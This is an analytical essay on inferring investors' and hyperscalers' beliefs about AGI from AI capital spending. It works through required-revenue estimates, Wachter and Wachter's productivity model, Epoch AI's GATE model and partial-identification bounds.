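In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium* (2020), Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan developed a test for whether firms hold mistaken beliefs about their rivals. They applied it to McDonald's and Burger King's decisions about where to open restaurants in the United Kingdom. The test relies on an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that a variable affects a choice in only one way. Here, the assumption is that the restaurants a rival had the year before affect what the rival does next but do not directly affect the other chain's profits. The other chain would therefore respond to those restaurants only because they change what it expects the rival to do.

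To recover those expectations, Aguirregabiria and Magesan also had to assume that the chains' expectations were correct in some markets, and they chose markets close to the rival's existing restaurants. They found significant evidence of mistaken expectations in other markets. When they instead assumed that expectations were correct everywhere, they substantially underestimated how much competition affected the chains.

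The method would be hard to apply to AGI. The restaurant chains made separate decisions in hundreds of local markets, while the hyperscalers compete largely in one global market. A rival's existing data centers also affect a hyperscaler's profits directly, because the two companies compete for the same customers.

Hyperscalers seem unlikely to seriously misjudge one another's spending over the next year or so, because they publish spending guidance and update it every quarter. They have much less information about spending in 2029, or about private companies that may never build what they announce. According to Kiplinger, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in September 2026 that he was confident in his own company's computing plans but worried about the world's. He was referring to new cloud companies that promise enormous amounts of computing without the revenue or buyers to support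 it. If he is right, a company that expands to keep up with those promises will have spent money to match capacity that is never built.

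## From capital spending to required revenue and adoption

Most public arguments from AI spending to AGI start with how much customers would have to spend each year to make the data centers a good investment. The answer is usually at least hundreds of billions of dollars, which can look like more than AI short of AGI could bring in. These arguments leave out rivals, funding limits and hurdle rates.

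### The steps of the calculation

1. Work out how much of the capital survives. If equipment loses a fraction δ of its value each year, a purchase of I made a years ago is now worth I(1 − δ)^a. The capital stock K is the sum of these values.
2. Convert the stock into an annual user cost, U = (r + δ)K. This is what the equipment must earn in a year to cover its depreciation and give investors their required return, r.
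3. Convert the user cost into revenue, R = U/m, where the margin m is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other operating costs, but before depreciation.
4. Compare R with what customers might pay, such as a monthly price times a number of users, or a share of the wages that AI could save.

The capacity in the running example costs 100. With a required return of 15% and depreciation of 25%, it must earn 40 in its first year. It is then worth 75, so it must earn 30 in its second year. At a margin of 60%, earning 40 in the first year would require revenue of about 67.

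These steps give a break-even revenue without using any probabilities. Inferring a belief about AGI from that figure requires further assumptions.

### From $2.45 trillion of capex to a 24% productivity gain

*The biggest bet in history*, posted on the forum LessWrong in mid-2026, makes the argument in full. It uses Wachter and Wachter's capex figures, which add up to $2.45 trillion for 2024 to 2027, and assumes that equipment loses 25% of its value a year. That leaves a stock of about $1.67 trillion. A reconstruction that treats each year's purchases as arriving in midyear comes close:

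| Year of purchase | Capex, $ billions | Value left at the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 226 | 83 |
| 2025 | 381 | 186 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 490 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 944 |
| Total | 2,452 | 1,703 |

More than half of the surviving stock comes from 2027 purchases, which the companies could still cut.

With a required return of 15%, the user cost is 40% of $1.67 trillion, or about $667 billion a year. Of this, $417 billion replaces lost value and $250 billion goes to investors.

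The post then compares the required $667 billion with the wages AI could save. US employers spend about $450 billion a year on software developers, including benefits. If AI replaced all of them and the hyperscalers kept a third of the savings, the hyperscalers would get only $150 billion. The post therefore includes all work that is within AI's current cognitive ability, needs little physical effort and faces no regulatory barrier. Wages for this work total $8.46 trillion a year, or 59% of the US wage bill, and the $667 billion is about 8% of them. If the hyperscalers keep a third of what AI saves, total savings must reach $2 trillion, a productivity gain of about 24% on this work.

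Savings of $2 trillion are about 6% of US GDP, or roughly nine to 13 times the 0.5–0.7% productivity gain that the economist Daron Acemoglu expected from AI over ten years. The post puts the required gain at about 50 times Acemoglu's estimate because it compares the 24%, which applies to only part of the wage bill, with his figure for the whole economy.

Two other simplifications affect the estimate in opposite directions. The post skips the third step by comparing gross profit with wages, although customers must also cover operating costs. With a margin of 60%, the hyperscalers would need revenue of $1.1 trillion, and the required productivity gain would rise to 39%. The post also assumes that savings on US wages pay for everything, but the hyperscalers sell worldwide. If half of the revenue came from abroad, the required gain would fall from 39% to about 20%.

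### How much of the savings the sellers keep

The one-third capture rate has less support than the other inputs, and the result is very sensitive to it. This table keeps the post's $667 billion:

| Share of savings the hyperscalers keep | Total savings required | Productivity gain on AI-addressable work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $6.7 trillion | 79% |
| 20% | $3.3 trillion | 39% |
| 33% | $2.0 trillion | 24% |
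| 45% | $1.5 trillion | 18% |

The post calls one-third generous and cites two studies. William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations in the United States from 1948 to 2001. Their share started at about 7%, and imitation eroded it by roughly 20% a year. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues studied 17 industrial innovations and found a median return of 25% to the innovator and 56% to society.

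Neither study establishes what share of savings to assume. Nordhaus measured profits above a normal return on investment, whereas the $667 billion is mostly depreciation and includes the normal return. Applying the 7% rate anyway would require savings of $9.5 trillion, more than all the wages in the base. Mansfield's ratio is 45%, so the post is wrong to put one-third at or above the top of the measured range. But 45% isn't a better estimate, because it is a ratio of two rates of return, not a share of savings.

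Competition is probably a better guide to the capture rate than past inventions are. According to the post, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about eight months behind the frontier and cost a twentieth as much. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia similarly argued in *AI's $600B Question* (2024) that computing sold by the hour was becoming a commodity and that new entrants would push its price down toward the cost of running it. But the shortages of late 2026 give sellers more pricing power than Cahn expected, at least until more capacity arrives.

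### Chip life, required return and margin

Companies write off servers over five or six years, but Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) argues that AI chips earn most of their return in about three. Its main evidence is the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 chip, which fell from nearly $8 in 2024 to below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 on the spot market in early 2026. Spot prices exaggerate the decline, since large cloud companies were still charging $2–3 in December 2025. An old chip also stays in service as long as it covers its running costs, even if it no longer repays its purchase price.

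The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the $681 billion user cost calculated with the reconstructed stock. It sets annual depreciation at one divided by the chip life in years, so a four-year life means 25% a year and a three-year life means 33%.

| Assumption changed | User cost, $ billions | Required revenue, $ billions | Share of AI-addressable wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
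| None (4 years, 15% return, 60% margin) | 681 | 1,135 | 13% |
| Chip life of 6 years | 611 | 1,019 | 12% |
| Chip life of 3 years | 722 | 1,203 | 14% |
| Chip life of 2 years | 731 | 1,219 | 14% |
| Return of 8% | 562 | 936 | 11% |
| Return of 25% | 851 | 1,419 | 17% |
| Margin of 75% | 681 | 908 | 11% |
| Margin of 40% | 681 | 1,703 | 20% |

With the most favorable value of all three, required revenue is about $630 billion. With the least favorable, it is $2.1 trillion.

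Chip life has little effect on the user cost for 2028, because chips that lose value faster also leave a smaller stock. However, the calculation starts at the end of 2027 and doesn't account for whether earlier purchases had earned back the value they lost. That lost value is $0.5 trillion with a six-year life and $1.3 trillion with a two-year life. If customers haven't paid for it by then, shareholders have lost the money.

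The requirement also grows if the companies keep building. S&P Global reports that analysts expect another $5.3 trillion of capex from the five hyperscalers by 2030. Under the starting assumptions, if spending stayed at the 2027 level, the user cost would reach about $1.2 trillion by the end of 2030.

### Why other estimates differ

Cahn has published the best-known series of required-revenue estimates. In September 2023, *AI’s $200B Question* started with Nvidia's expected chip sales of $50 billion a year. Cahn doubled this to include the other costs of a data center, then doubled it again so that whoever used the chips could earn a 50% margin, which gave $200 billion. The same method gave $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. *AI’s $1.5T Question* updated the estimate to $1.5 trillion in July 2026.

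Each of these figures is the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their lifetime, not annual revenue. The figures since ChatGPT's launch total roughly $3 trillion. The original version of the calculation included no profit for the cloud companies. The multiplier is constant, so the rise from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion comes entirely from higher spending.

In research published in November 2025, JPMorgan estimated that AI investment would need to generate $650 billion in annual revenue to earn a 10% return, or $35 a month from every iPhone user (J.P. Morgan Asset Management, *How is AI being monetized?*, 2026). *AI Infrastructure Demands $650 Billion in Annual Revenue for Viable Returns* puts that investment at more than $5 trillion over five years. In June 2026 the bank raised its investment estimate from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion (Estrada, *What bubble?*, 2026). At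 the same ratio of revenue to investment, the required revenue would rise to about $700 billion a year.

Annual revenue of $650 billion is a much easier target than the LessWrong one, but it is only 13% of the $5 trillion investment. Even with no operating costs, repaying that investment with a 10% return would take about 15 years. Buildings and power equipment might last that long, but the chips will not.

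In *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), the consulting firm Bain estimated that the world would need $500 billion of capex a year by 2030 and $2 trillion of annual revenue to fund it profitably. It expected revenue to fall $800 billion short. The estimate uses a one-to-four ratio of capex to revenue, which Bain considers sustainable for cloud providers in its *Technology Report*. AWS far exceeded that ratio in the third quarter of 2026, with $51.1 billion of capex and $46 billion of revenue. This doesn't show that AWS is overbuilding, because a business growing by 39% a year can spend ahead of its revenue for a while.

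In 2025, the bond manager PIMCO estimated how many users $200 billion of servers could support. It assumed that each server would cost $350,000, produce 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and run half the time. The result was 4.9 billion monthly users, though small changes in the assumptions give anywhere from 2 billion to 8 billion. At $20 a month each, 4.9 billion users would pay $1.2 trillion a year. If all of that came from wages, labor's share of US national income would fall by four percentage points.

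PIMCO's figure is what the servers could earn at full capacity, which is far more than they need to earn. At the LessWrong post's user cost of 40%, $200 billion of servers must earn $80 billion a year, or about $1.36 a month from each user.

The last column below puts the estimates on a common scale, assuming a four-year equipment life for JPMorgan and PIMCO and steady spending for Bain.

| Estimate | Starting point | Result | Lifetime revenue per dollar invested |
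| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cahn, September 2023 | $50 billion a year of Nvidia chips | $200 billion over the chips' life | $2 |
| Bain, September 2025 | $500 billion of capex a year | $2 trillion a year | $4 |
| PIMCO, 2025 | $200 billion of servers | $1.2 trillion a year | $24 |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management, citing November 2025 research | Over $5 trillion in five years | $650 billion a year | $0.52 |
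| LessWrong post, mid-2026 | Stock of $1.67 trillion | $667 billion of gross profit a year | $1.60 of gross profit |
| Cahn, July 2026 | About $750 billion of capex | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life | $2 |

JPMorgan's annual figure is nearly the same as the LessWrong post's, but this is a coincidence. The investment in JPMorgan's estimate is three times as large, and the implied annual charge per dollar invested is about a third as high.

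### What AI earns now

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company extrapolates this figure from 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions. Its actual revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in early October, or $70 billion under Anthropic's accounting method (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). When a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales.

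OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $151 billion a year on Anthropic's accounting basis, or $131 billion using OpenAI's own accounting. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined figure at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August.

The clouds are larger, but their totals include a lot of ordinary computing. These figures come from Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*:

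| Cloud | Third-quarter revenue, 2026 | Annualized | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | $46.0 billion | $184 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | $133 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $123 billion | 103% |

The three clouds' combined annualized revenue rose by about $157 billion in a year. Figures for AI alone are scarcer. Gaslamp's *Berkeley Agentic AI Summit 2026 takeaways* gives annualized AI revenue of $37 billion for Microsoft and more than $25 billion for AWS, but it is a secondhand source and does not date the figures.

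Adding the labs' revenue to the clouds' would count some money twice, because the labs pay the clouds for computing. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025. Cahn's assumption that the user of the chips earns a 50% margin now looks about right for at least one large customer.

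Current AI revenue is well below what the spending requires, but the usual comparison exaggerates the gap because it compares 2026 revenue with the capital stock at the end of 2027. The stock at the end of 2026 will be about $1 trillion, with a user cost of $405 billion. The labs' revenue is also growing quickly. At its 2026 growth rate, it would rise from $151 billion to $1.1 trillion in a little over a year, or in almost three years if it only doubled each year. The hyperscalers would receive only part of this money, though they also earn from AI in ways that don't involve the labs, such as better-targeted advertising.

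### Required revenue and expected revenue

The LessWrong post infers what the hyperscalers' finance departments believe from the revenue the companies need. But a company can invest without thinking the required revenue is likely. Suppose managers see a 25% chance that the hardware earns $2 trillion a year and a 75% chance that it earns $223 billion. The average is $667 billion, so the investment breaks even on average, although they think it will probably lose money.

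Managers may also accept a return below 15%, or invest to protect other businesses. Research Affiliates thinks these choices could be sensible for each company and still ruin returns for the industry, as happened when telecommunications companies overbuilt fiber networks in the 1990s. The post mentions the possibility that the hyperscalers all know one of them will lose and each hopes the loser will be another company, but sets it aside.

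Amazon, at least, has a stated forecast to compare with the requirement. By the end of 2027, its purchases since 2024 will be worth about $471 billion at 25% depreciation, so they must earn $189 billion a year. Two years of the 40% growth that Andy Jassy forecasts for AWS would raise its annualized revenue to $361 billion, which would yield $216 billion at a 60% margin.

Amazon would therefore meet the requirement if its chief executive is right, although purchases in 2028 will raise the requirement. The comparison is approximate because Amazon's capex includes warehouses and AWS's revenue includes ordinary computing. Jassy also thinks AWS could reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to 10 years (Bishop, 2026, *Andy Jassy’s prediction*), which would take growth of 18–40% a year. That forecast may depend on much more capable AI, but it doesn't obviously require AGI.

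Some of the expected revenue is already under contract. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027. A cloud provider with such a contract needs to believe that Anthropic can pay, but not necessarily that AGI is near.

### Required revenue and AGI

Even if managers expected revenue of this size, they might not expect AGI. The $8.46 trillion in the post covers only work within AI's current cognitive ability, so on the post's assumptions the hyperscalers could recover their investment if employers made much wider use of AI no more capable than today's. A 24% gain, or 39% with operating costs included, could come from tools that do only part of many people's jobs.

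A low capture rate makes the argument for AGI stronger. If the sellers keep only 10% of the savings and have a 60% margin, the required savings are $11 trillion, more than all the wages in the base. AI would then have to take over work it can't do now, or create a great deal of value beyond wage savings.

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), Cahn made a more limited claim, that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments then being proposed for the next decade, with talk of 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centers. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year. At that rate, 250 gigawatts would cost $2.5–3.75 trillion a year, or 17–26% of the US wage bill. The claim is plausible at that scale, but much less so for the capex planned through 2027. Cahn saw AGI as the aim of Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, but excluded Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to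 be building for wider adoption of existing AI.

Cahn then imagined a "market-implied AGI probability" that depends on total data center capex, and argued that it was rising while scientists' estimates fell. Capex alone cannot determine this probability, because the same total could reflect higher expected revenue from ordinary AI. A few months later, in *AI in 2026*, he predicted that AGI would be delayed while adoption sped up. The labs' revenue has since more than quadrupled.

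AGI could also arrive without the revenue. According to the post, if open-weight models catch up, competition could eliminate the profits however good AI becomes, as it did for fiber-optic investors who were right about the internet. The post also describes the opposite case, in which governments ban open-weight models and the hyperscalers get paid whether or not AI transforms the economy. A finance department that expected such a ban could therefore approve the spending without expecting AGI. It might also reject the spending despite being sure of AGI, if it expected open-weight models to catch up.

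## Inferring expectations with a full economic model

An economic model adds a rule for how much companies invest, which a required-revenue calculation lacks. Wachter and Wachter use such a rule to work backward from actual spending to the expectation that would make it worthwhile, while Epoch AI works forward from assumptions about automation to how much the world should spend.

### From capital spending to a productivity boom

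Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's output is

Y = z^(1−α) K^α,

where K is its capital, z is its productivity and α, capital's share of income, is one-third. Each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. Firms keep investing until the last unit earns just enough to cover its user cost, the required return r plus depreciation δ:

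α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ, which rearranges to K = z × [α/(r + δ)]^(1/(1−α)).

The best capital stock is therefore proportional to productivity. If r and δ don't change, firms that want 2.7 times as much capital must believe that productivity has risen 2.7-fold. The part in brackets cancels, so the result does not depend on the level of the required return.

The next step is to estimate how much more capital the firms want. No company reports its stock of AI capital, so Wachter and Wachter estimate it from spending in 2022, before the buildout began. They assume that the five hyperscalers' $155 billion of capex that year only replaced what wore out. If equipment loses 25% of its value a year, the stock was $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion.

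Actual and projected capex for 2024–2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. In the model, firms expand to their new target in the first year and then replace what wears out for three more. If m is the rise in productivity, they spend

620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m].

This equals 2,452 when m is 2.69. Of the total, $155 billion replaces old equipment in the first year, $1,047 billion expands the stock to $1,667 billion, and $1,250 billion maintains the larger stock. Using the higher guidance that the four largest firms had given by October adds about $40 billion to the 2026 figure and leaves the multiple at 2.7.

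The 2.7 figure applies only to the AI sector, as Jessica Wachter explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026) after some readers misunderstood it. Because the sector starts at about 3% of the economy, the boom adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030.

Higher expected demand could also explain the investment that the model attributes to expected productivity. The model has no separate price for AI services, but one is easy to add. If customers became willing to pay 93% more for the same output, firms would want the same 2.7-fold increase in capital with no change in technology. A cloud company that expected a surge in ordinary demand could therefore spend as much as one that expected a technological breakthrough.

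### The estimate for each company

Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company, using its own 2022 spending as the starting point.

| Company | Capex in 2022, $ billions | Capex in 2024–2027, $ billions | Implied rise in productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0-fold |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5-fold |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1-fold |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6-fold |
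| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1-fold |
| All five | 155 | 2,452 | 2.7-fold |

Oracle's multiple is high mainly because its capex started so small, so it doesn't show that Oracle is three times as optimistic as Amazon. Oracle's filings show capex of $4.5 billion in 2022, and using that instead of the rounded $5 billion raises the multiple to 6.7. Starting from its 2023 capex of $8.7 billion lowers it to 3.7.

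Amazon's multiple is probably too low because its capex includes warehouses and trucks. If these made up half of its 2022 capex and Amazon kept spending the same amount on them each year, its multiple for AI would be 3.0.

### What comes from capex and what does not

The only expectation Wachter and Wachter infer from capex is the size of the boom. Their growth forecasts also depend on the probability of further booms, each of which would multiply productivity by another 2.7, and they get that probability from elsewhere.

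For 2028 and 2029 they simply set the chance at 50% a year, with any boom arriving the year after. They point to how widely forecasts of AGI vary, and choose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. "The best way to model nobody knows is a coin flip," Jessica Wachter said on The Capitol Forum's call. Two coin flips produce three scenarios:

| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Amount AI adds to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
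| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

After that the chance drops to 4% a year, based on stock prices. The S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06% in May 2026. If investors require a return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A boom raises productivity by 169%, so an annual chance of 0.07/1.69, or 4%, would produce that growth on average. This calculation treats the whole index as the AI sector and attributes all of its growth to booms. If two of the seven percentage points came from ordinary growth, the chance would be 3%.

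Neither probability affects the multiple of 2.7. In the model, firms do not foresee the 50% chance until 2028, so their spending before then responds only to a boom that has already happened. Wachter and Wachter admit that this is unrealistic, and say that if firms foresaw the chance earlier, part of the spending would be a bet on future booms and the multiple would be somewhat lower.

Their investment condition can show how much lower. Suppose that in each year from 2024 to 2027, firms saw a chance p of a boom in the following year, but none arrived. The capital they want is then higher by a factor of

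[1 − p + p × m^(2/3)]^(3/2).

Every entry in the table is consistent with the same $2,452 billion of capex.

| Chance each year of a boom still to come | Size of each boom, if one happened before 2024 | Size of the boom, if none has happened yet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.7-fold | No size is large enough |
| 10% | 2.4-fold | 33-fold |
| 25% | 2.1-fold | 10-fold |
| 50% | 1.9-fold | 4.9-fold |

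The more elaborate model still has the trade-off between probability and payoff from the running example. To infer a probability from capex, an analyst would need to know the size of the boom from another source.

A boom in the model also falls far short of AGI. Wachter and Wachter translate Amodei's "country of geniuses" into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. That would add about $52 trillion of output, 22 times what the AI sector produces after the first boom. Reaching it would take roughly three more booms, and their window allows at most two. Under the scenarios, Amodei's prediction therefore has no chance of coming true by 2030, however much the hyperscalers spend. The paper does not estimate the probability of AGI from capex.

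### How much the 2.7 depends on its inputs

The required return cancels only if it is the same before and after the boom. If it fell from 15% to 10%, the user cost would fall from 40% to 35%, and firms would want (0.40/0.35)^1.5, or 1.22, times as much capital even if productivity had not changed. The change in productivity would then have to account for only a 2.2-fold increase in capital.

Wachter and Wachter argue that required returns rose during this period, if they changed at all, so 2.7 is more likely to be too low. The rise in bond yields supports this. Companies also adjust their hurdle rates slowly, so the rates they use may have barely moved. A lower required return can't explain the whole buildout, because it would have had to fall to about −4% to do so.

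Depreciation matters about as much. In an appendix, Wachter and Wachter consider a data center in which buildings and power equipment make up a third of the cost and lose 5% of their value a year, while the computing equipment loses 20%. The average is 15%, which raises the starting stock to $1,033 billion and lowers the multiple to 2.2. They keep 2.7 as their main estimate because they regard the boom as a real change in productivity, which shouldn't depend on depreciation conventions. This isn't a strong defense, since the 2.7 also depends on a depreciation assumption.

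The timing of the spending has the opposite effect. The model has firms spend $1.2 trillion in 2024 and $417 billion a year after that, but actual capex started at $226 billion and should reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. Much of the equipment will therefore still be new at the end of 2027. Adding up the purchases year by year gives a stock of $2.16 trillion, 3.5 times the starting stock. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for later spending.

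The table shows these tests and a few others.

| Change to the calculation | Implied rise in productivity |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.7-fold |
| Required return falls from 15% to 10% | 2.2-fold |
| Required return rises from 15% to 20% | 3.2-fold |
| Depreciation is 15% | 2.2-fold |
| Depreciation is 15% and the required return falls to 10% | 1.7-fold |
| Capex in 2027 stays at the 2026 level | 2.4-fold |
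| xAI and specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave are included | 2.9-fold |
| Purchases count in the year they happen | 3.5-fold |
| Half of 2022 capex was not for AI, and that part stays constant | 4.4-fold |

Under all of these assumptions, the hyperscalers are investing as if the business that uses their capital will be much larger than it was in 2022. Even if the model describes their decisions correctly, its estimate of how much larger is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

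### Bubbles, races and cautious managers

Wachter and Wachter say that their method identifies the boom that managers believe has occurred, which may differ from what has actually occurred. Managers could be caught up in a bubble, as they were in the fiber boom. That would be a serious problem for a GDP forecast but is less of one for inferring beliefs, because managers who are wrong about AI still spend according to what they think.

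The inference fails if managers are not trying to earn a return. On The Capitol Forum's call, Jessica Wachter confirmed that the paper assumes the investments are rational. If companies were investing just because they wanted to, she said, "that would be a problem for our story." She also said that the model leaves out bailouts. In the running example, a firm that expected the government to cover half its loss would need only a 6.3% chance of AGI to invest, instead of 11.8%.

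A race between companies distorts the estimate too. If the winner takes most of the market, each company may invest as if it will win, and their combined spending will then exceed what any single set of consistent beliefs could justify. Wachter and Wachter offer the company-by-company figures as a partial answer, since even a company that expected to be the only survivor would need productivity to at least double.

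This answer doesn't separate productivity from market share. Suppose five equal firms serve a market that isn't growing. Each would want 2.7 times as much capital if it expected its share to rise from 20% to 54%, but only one firm can hold more than half the market, so at least four of them would be wrong.

Other errors would make 2.7 too low. Managers may avoid risk, stick to what they have done before or prefer a quiet life, any of which would lead them to invest less than their beliefs justify. A company protecting a monopoly would also invest less, because extra capacity lowers prices. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* adds that the estimate would be a lower bound if firms could not get all the computing power they wanted, and an overestimate if they were overbuilding or racing. Microsoft was short of capacity in 2026 and was also competing with the other hyperscalers, so both biases could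 apply to it.

### GATE and the spending that would be optimal

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of how AI automation and the world economy affect each other. It works in three steps:

1. Spending on chips, data centers and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
2. Effective compute determines the share of work tasks that AI can do. By default this is 10% at the start of 2025, and it reaches 100% when developers can train a model with about 60 billion times the effective compute of the largest model at that time.
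3. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and several kinds of investment each year, for the benefit of a typical household. The planner discounts the future at 5% a year and has a relative risk aversion of 1.45. Epoch AI used a planner and left out companies to avoid guessing how AI markets will work, and it lists the lack of competition between AI companies among the model's limitations.

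In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24% of world output. The five hyperscalers' capex that year was $381 billion, about one sixty-sixth as much. The planner invests this much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task could produce much of what they produce, so developing it sooner is worth an enormous upfront investment.

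Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's investment figure by adding two frictions. Companies that do research capture only part of its benefits, so they had the planner count each dollar of research as ten cents. This barely changed the first year's investment. They then also had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both frictions, investment fell to about 15% of world output. On the model's default estimate of world output, that is $16.5 trillion, still 43 times what the hyperscalers spent.

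### Three readings of the gap

Disbelief in AGI could explain the gap, but investors would probably have to think full automation very unlikely. The planner in the default simulation is certain that full automation is achievable, and real investors are not. When Potlogea and Ho lowered the probability to 50%, though, investment fell by less than two-fifths. If every further halving of the probability cut investment by the same proportion, investors would have to put the chance of full automation at about 0.2% to justify what the hyperscalers spent in 2025.

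Disbelief in AGI alone might not explain the gap. In the default simulation, economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, so a planner who gave AGI no chance could still want to invest heavily. Investors would also have to doubt far less capable AI.

A second reading is that investors believe in AGI but can't act on that belief, or wouldn't profit if they did. GATE's planner can redirect a quarter of the world's output, while a company has to persuade lenders and wait for chips and power. GATE does include costs for expanding computing quickly, but the paper describes their size as highly uncertain and says that energy and chip manufacturing might limit growth in ways the model misses.

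The planner also counts benefits to society that a company ignores because they don't add to its own revenue. The research friction doesn't correct for this, because it lowers the return on research but not on data centers. In the running example, suppose the capacity is worth 400 to society if AGI arrives, and the firm keeps only a third of that. The firm's break-even probability is then 40/(133 − 60), or 55%, compared with 11.8% for the planner. A firm that gave AGI a 50% chance would therefore turn down an investment that the planner would make.

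The remaining possibility is that the model is wrong. By default, it forecasts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this far too aggressive to be plausible, and it astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. A model that overstates growth this much will probably also overstate how much it is worth spending to get that growth.

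In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model but warned that its predictions might be fragile because it keeps the relationship between human and AI work fixed. He also said that in winner-take-all markets, companies might invest more in research than a planner would, which would make the shortfall in actual spending even harder to explain.

Potlogea and Ho do not claim to know which explanation is right. Besides the frictions they tested, they suggest that investors may expect regulation or high taxes on AI profits, may be unsure how much automating physical work will cost, or may be held back by ambiguity aversion, conformism, or a bias toward expecting normality. They also accept that investors may see flaws in the model. They still count the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, to be weighed against the harms AI might cause.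 This claim is about what would be good for society, so it could be true whatever the hyperscalers believe.

Of the three readings, model error and constraints seem more convincing than disbelief. A model whose spending estimate is off by a factor of 66 is a poor way to measure something as subtle as a company's confidence in AGI, and companies do face limits on funding, supply and profits.

An analyst could instead adjust GATE until its optimal investment matched actual spending, then infer investors' beliefs from the adjusted model. The GATE paper suggests matching the model to current compute spending as one way to explore it. But many different adjustments could produce a match. The analyst could lower the chance of full automation or raise the computing power it requires, for which Epoch AI gives a range of 10^33 to 10^41 operations. A higher discount rate, more risk aversion or steeper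 costs of expansion would also reduce investment, and none of those is a belief about AGI.

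## Bounds on belief under weaker assumptions

An analyst could adjust GATE in many ways to match actual spending, and each would imply a different belief about AGI. The analyst can instead report the full range of beliefs that fit the spending under assumptions that are easy to defend. Economists call this approach partial identification.

### Ranges and credibility

Missing data provide a simple example, adapted from *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026). Suppose 60% of companies answer a survey that asks whether they expect AGI by 2032, and half of those say yes. That is 30% of all companies, and the 40% that didn't answer might all expect AGI by then or all doubt it, so the true share is between 30% and 70%. An analyst who assumes that the silent companies resemble the others gets exactly 50%, but some may have stayed silent because of what they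 expect. Surveying more companies would not narrow the range if the same share refused to answer.

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but make the result less credible. In 2003 Manski named this tradeoff the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He recommends starting with weak assumptions that most researchers would accept, then adding stronger ones to see how much each one narrows the range.

Many researchers dislike this approach because the ranges can be very wide. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, but later decided that the error ranges it gave were too wide to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the evidence supports, and that people can still use one to make decisions.

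### What a purchase and a refusal reveal

In the running example, buying the capacity shows that the firm's probability of AGI is at least the break-even 11.8%. Refusing an investment can provide an upper bound. Suppose the firm could also have spent another 100 on an expansion worth 250 with AGI and 30 without it, but declined. The expansion would break even at

(100 − 30) / (250 − 30) = 31.8%.

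A firm that cares only about expected value would have expanded if it thought the probability of AGI was above 31.8%. Its belief is therefore between 11.8% and 31.8%.

Outsiders don't know the payoffs this precisely. Suppose the analyst knows only that the original capacity is worth 200 to 800 with AGI and 40 to 90 without it. The break-even probability is 10/710, or 1.4%, with the best payoffs in those ranges and 60/160, or 37.5%, with the worst. Because the analyst cannot rule out the best payoffs, they can conclude from the purchase only that the firm assigns AGI a probability of at least 1.4%.

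The refusal also becomes less informative. If the expansion's payoffs are uncertain in the same proportions, they are 125 to 500 with AGI and 20 to 45 without it. The upper bound must hold even at the lowest payoffs, 125 and 20, which raises it to 80/105, or 76.2%. If the expansion might be worth less than 100 even with AGI, there is no upper bound, since even a firm certain of AGI would decline it.

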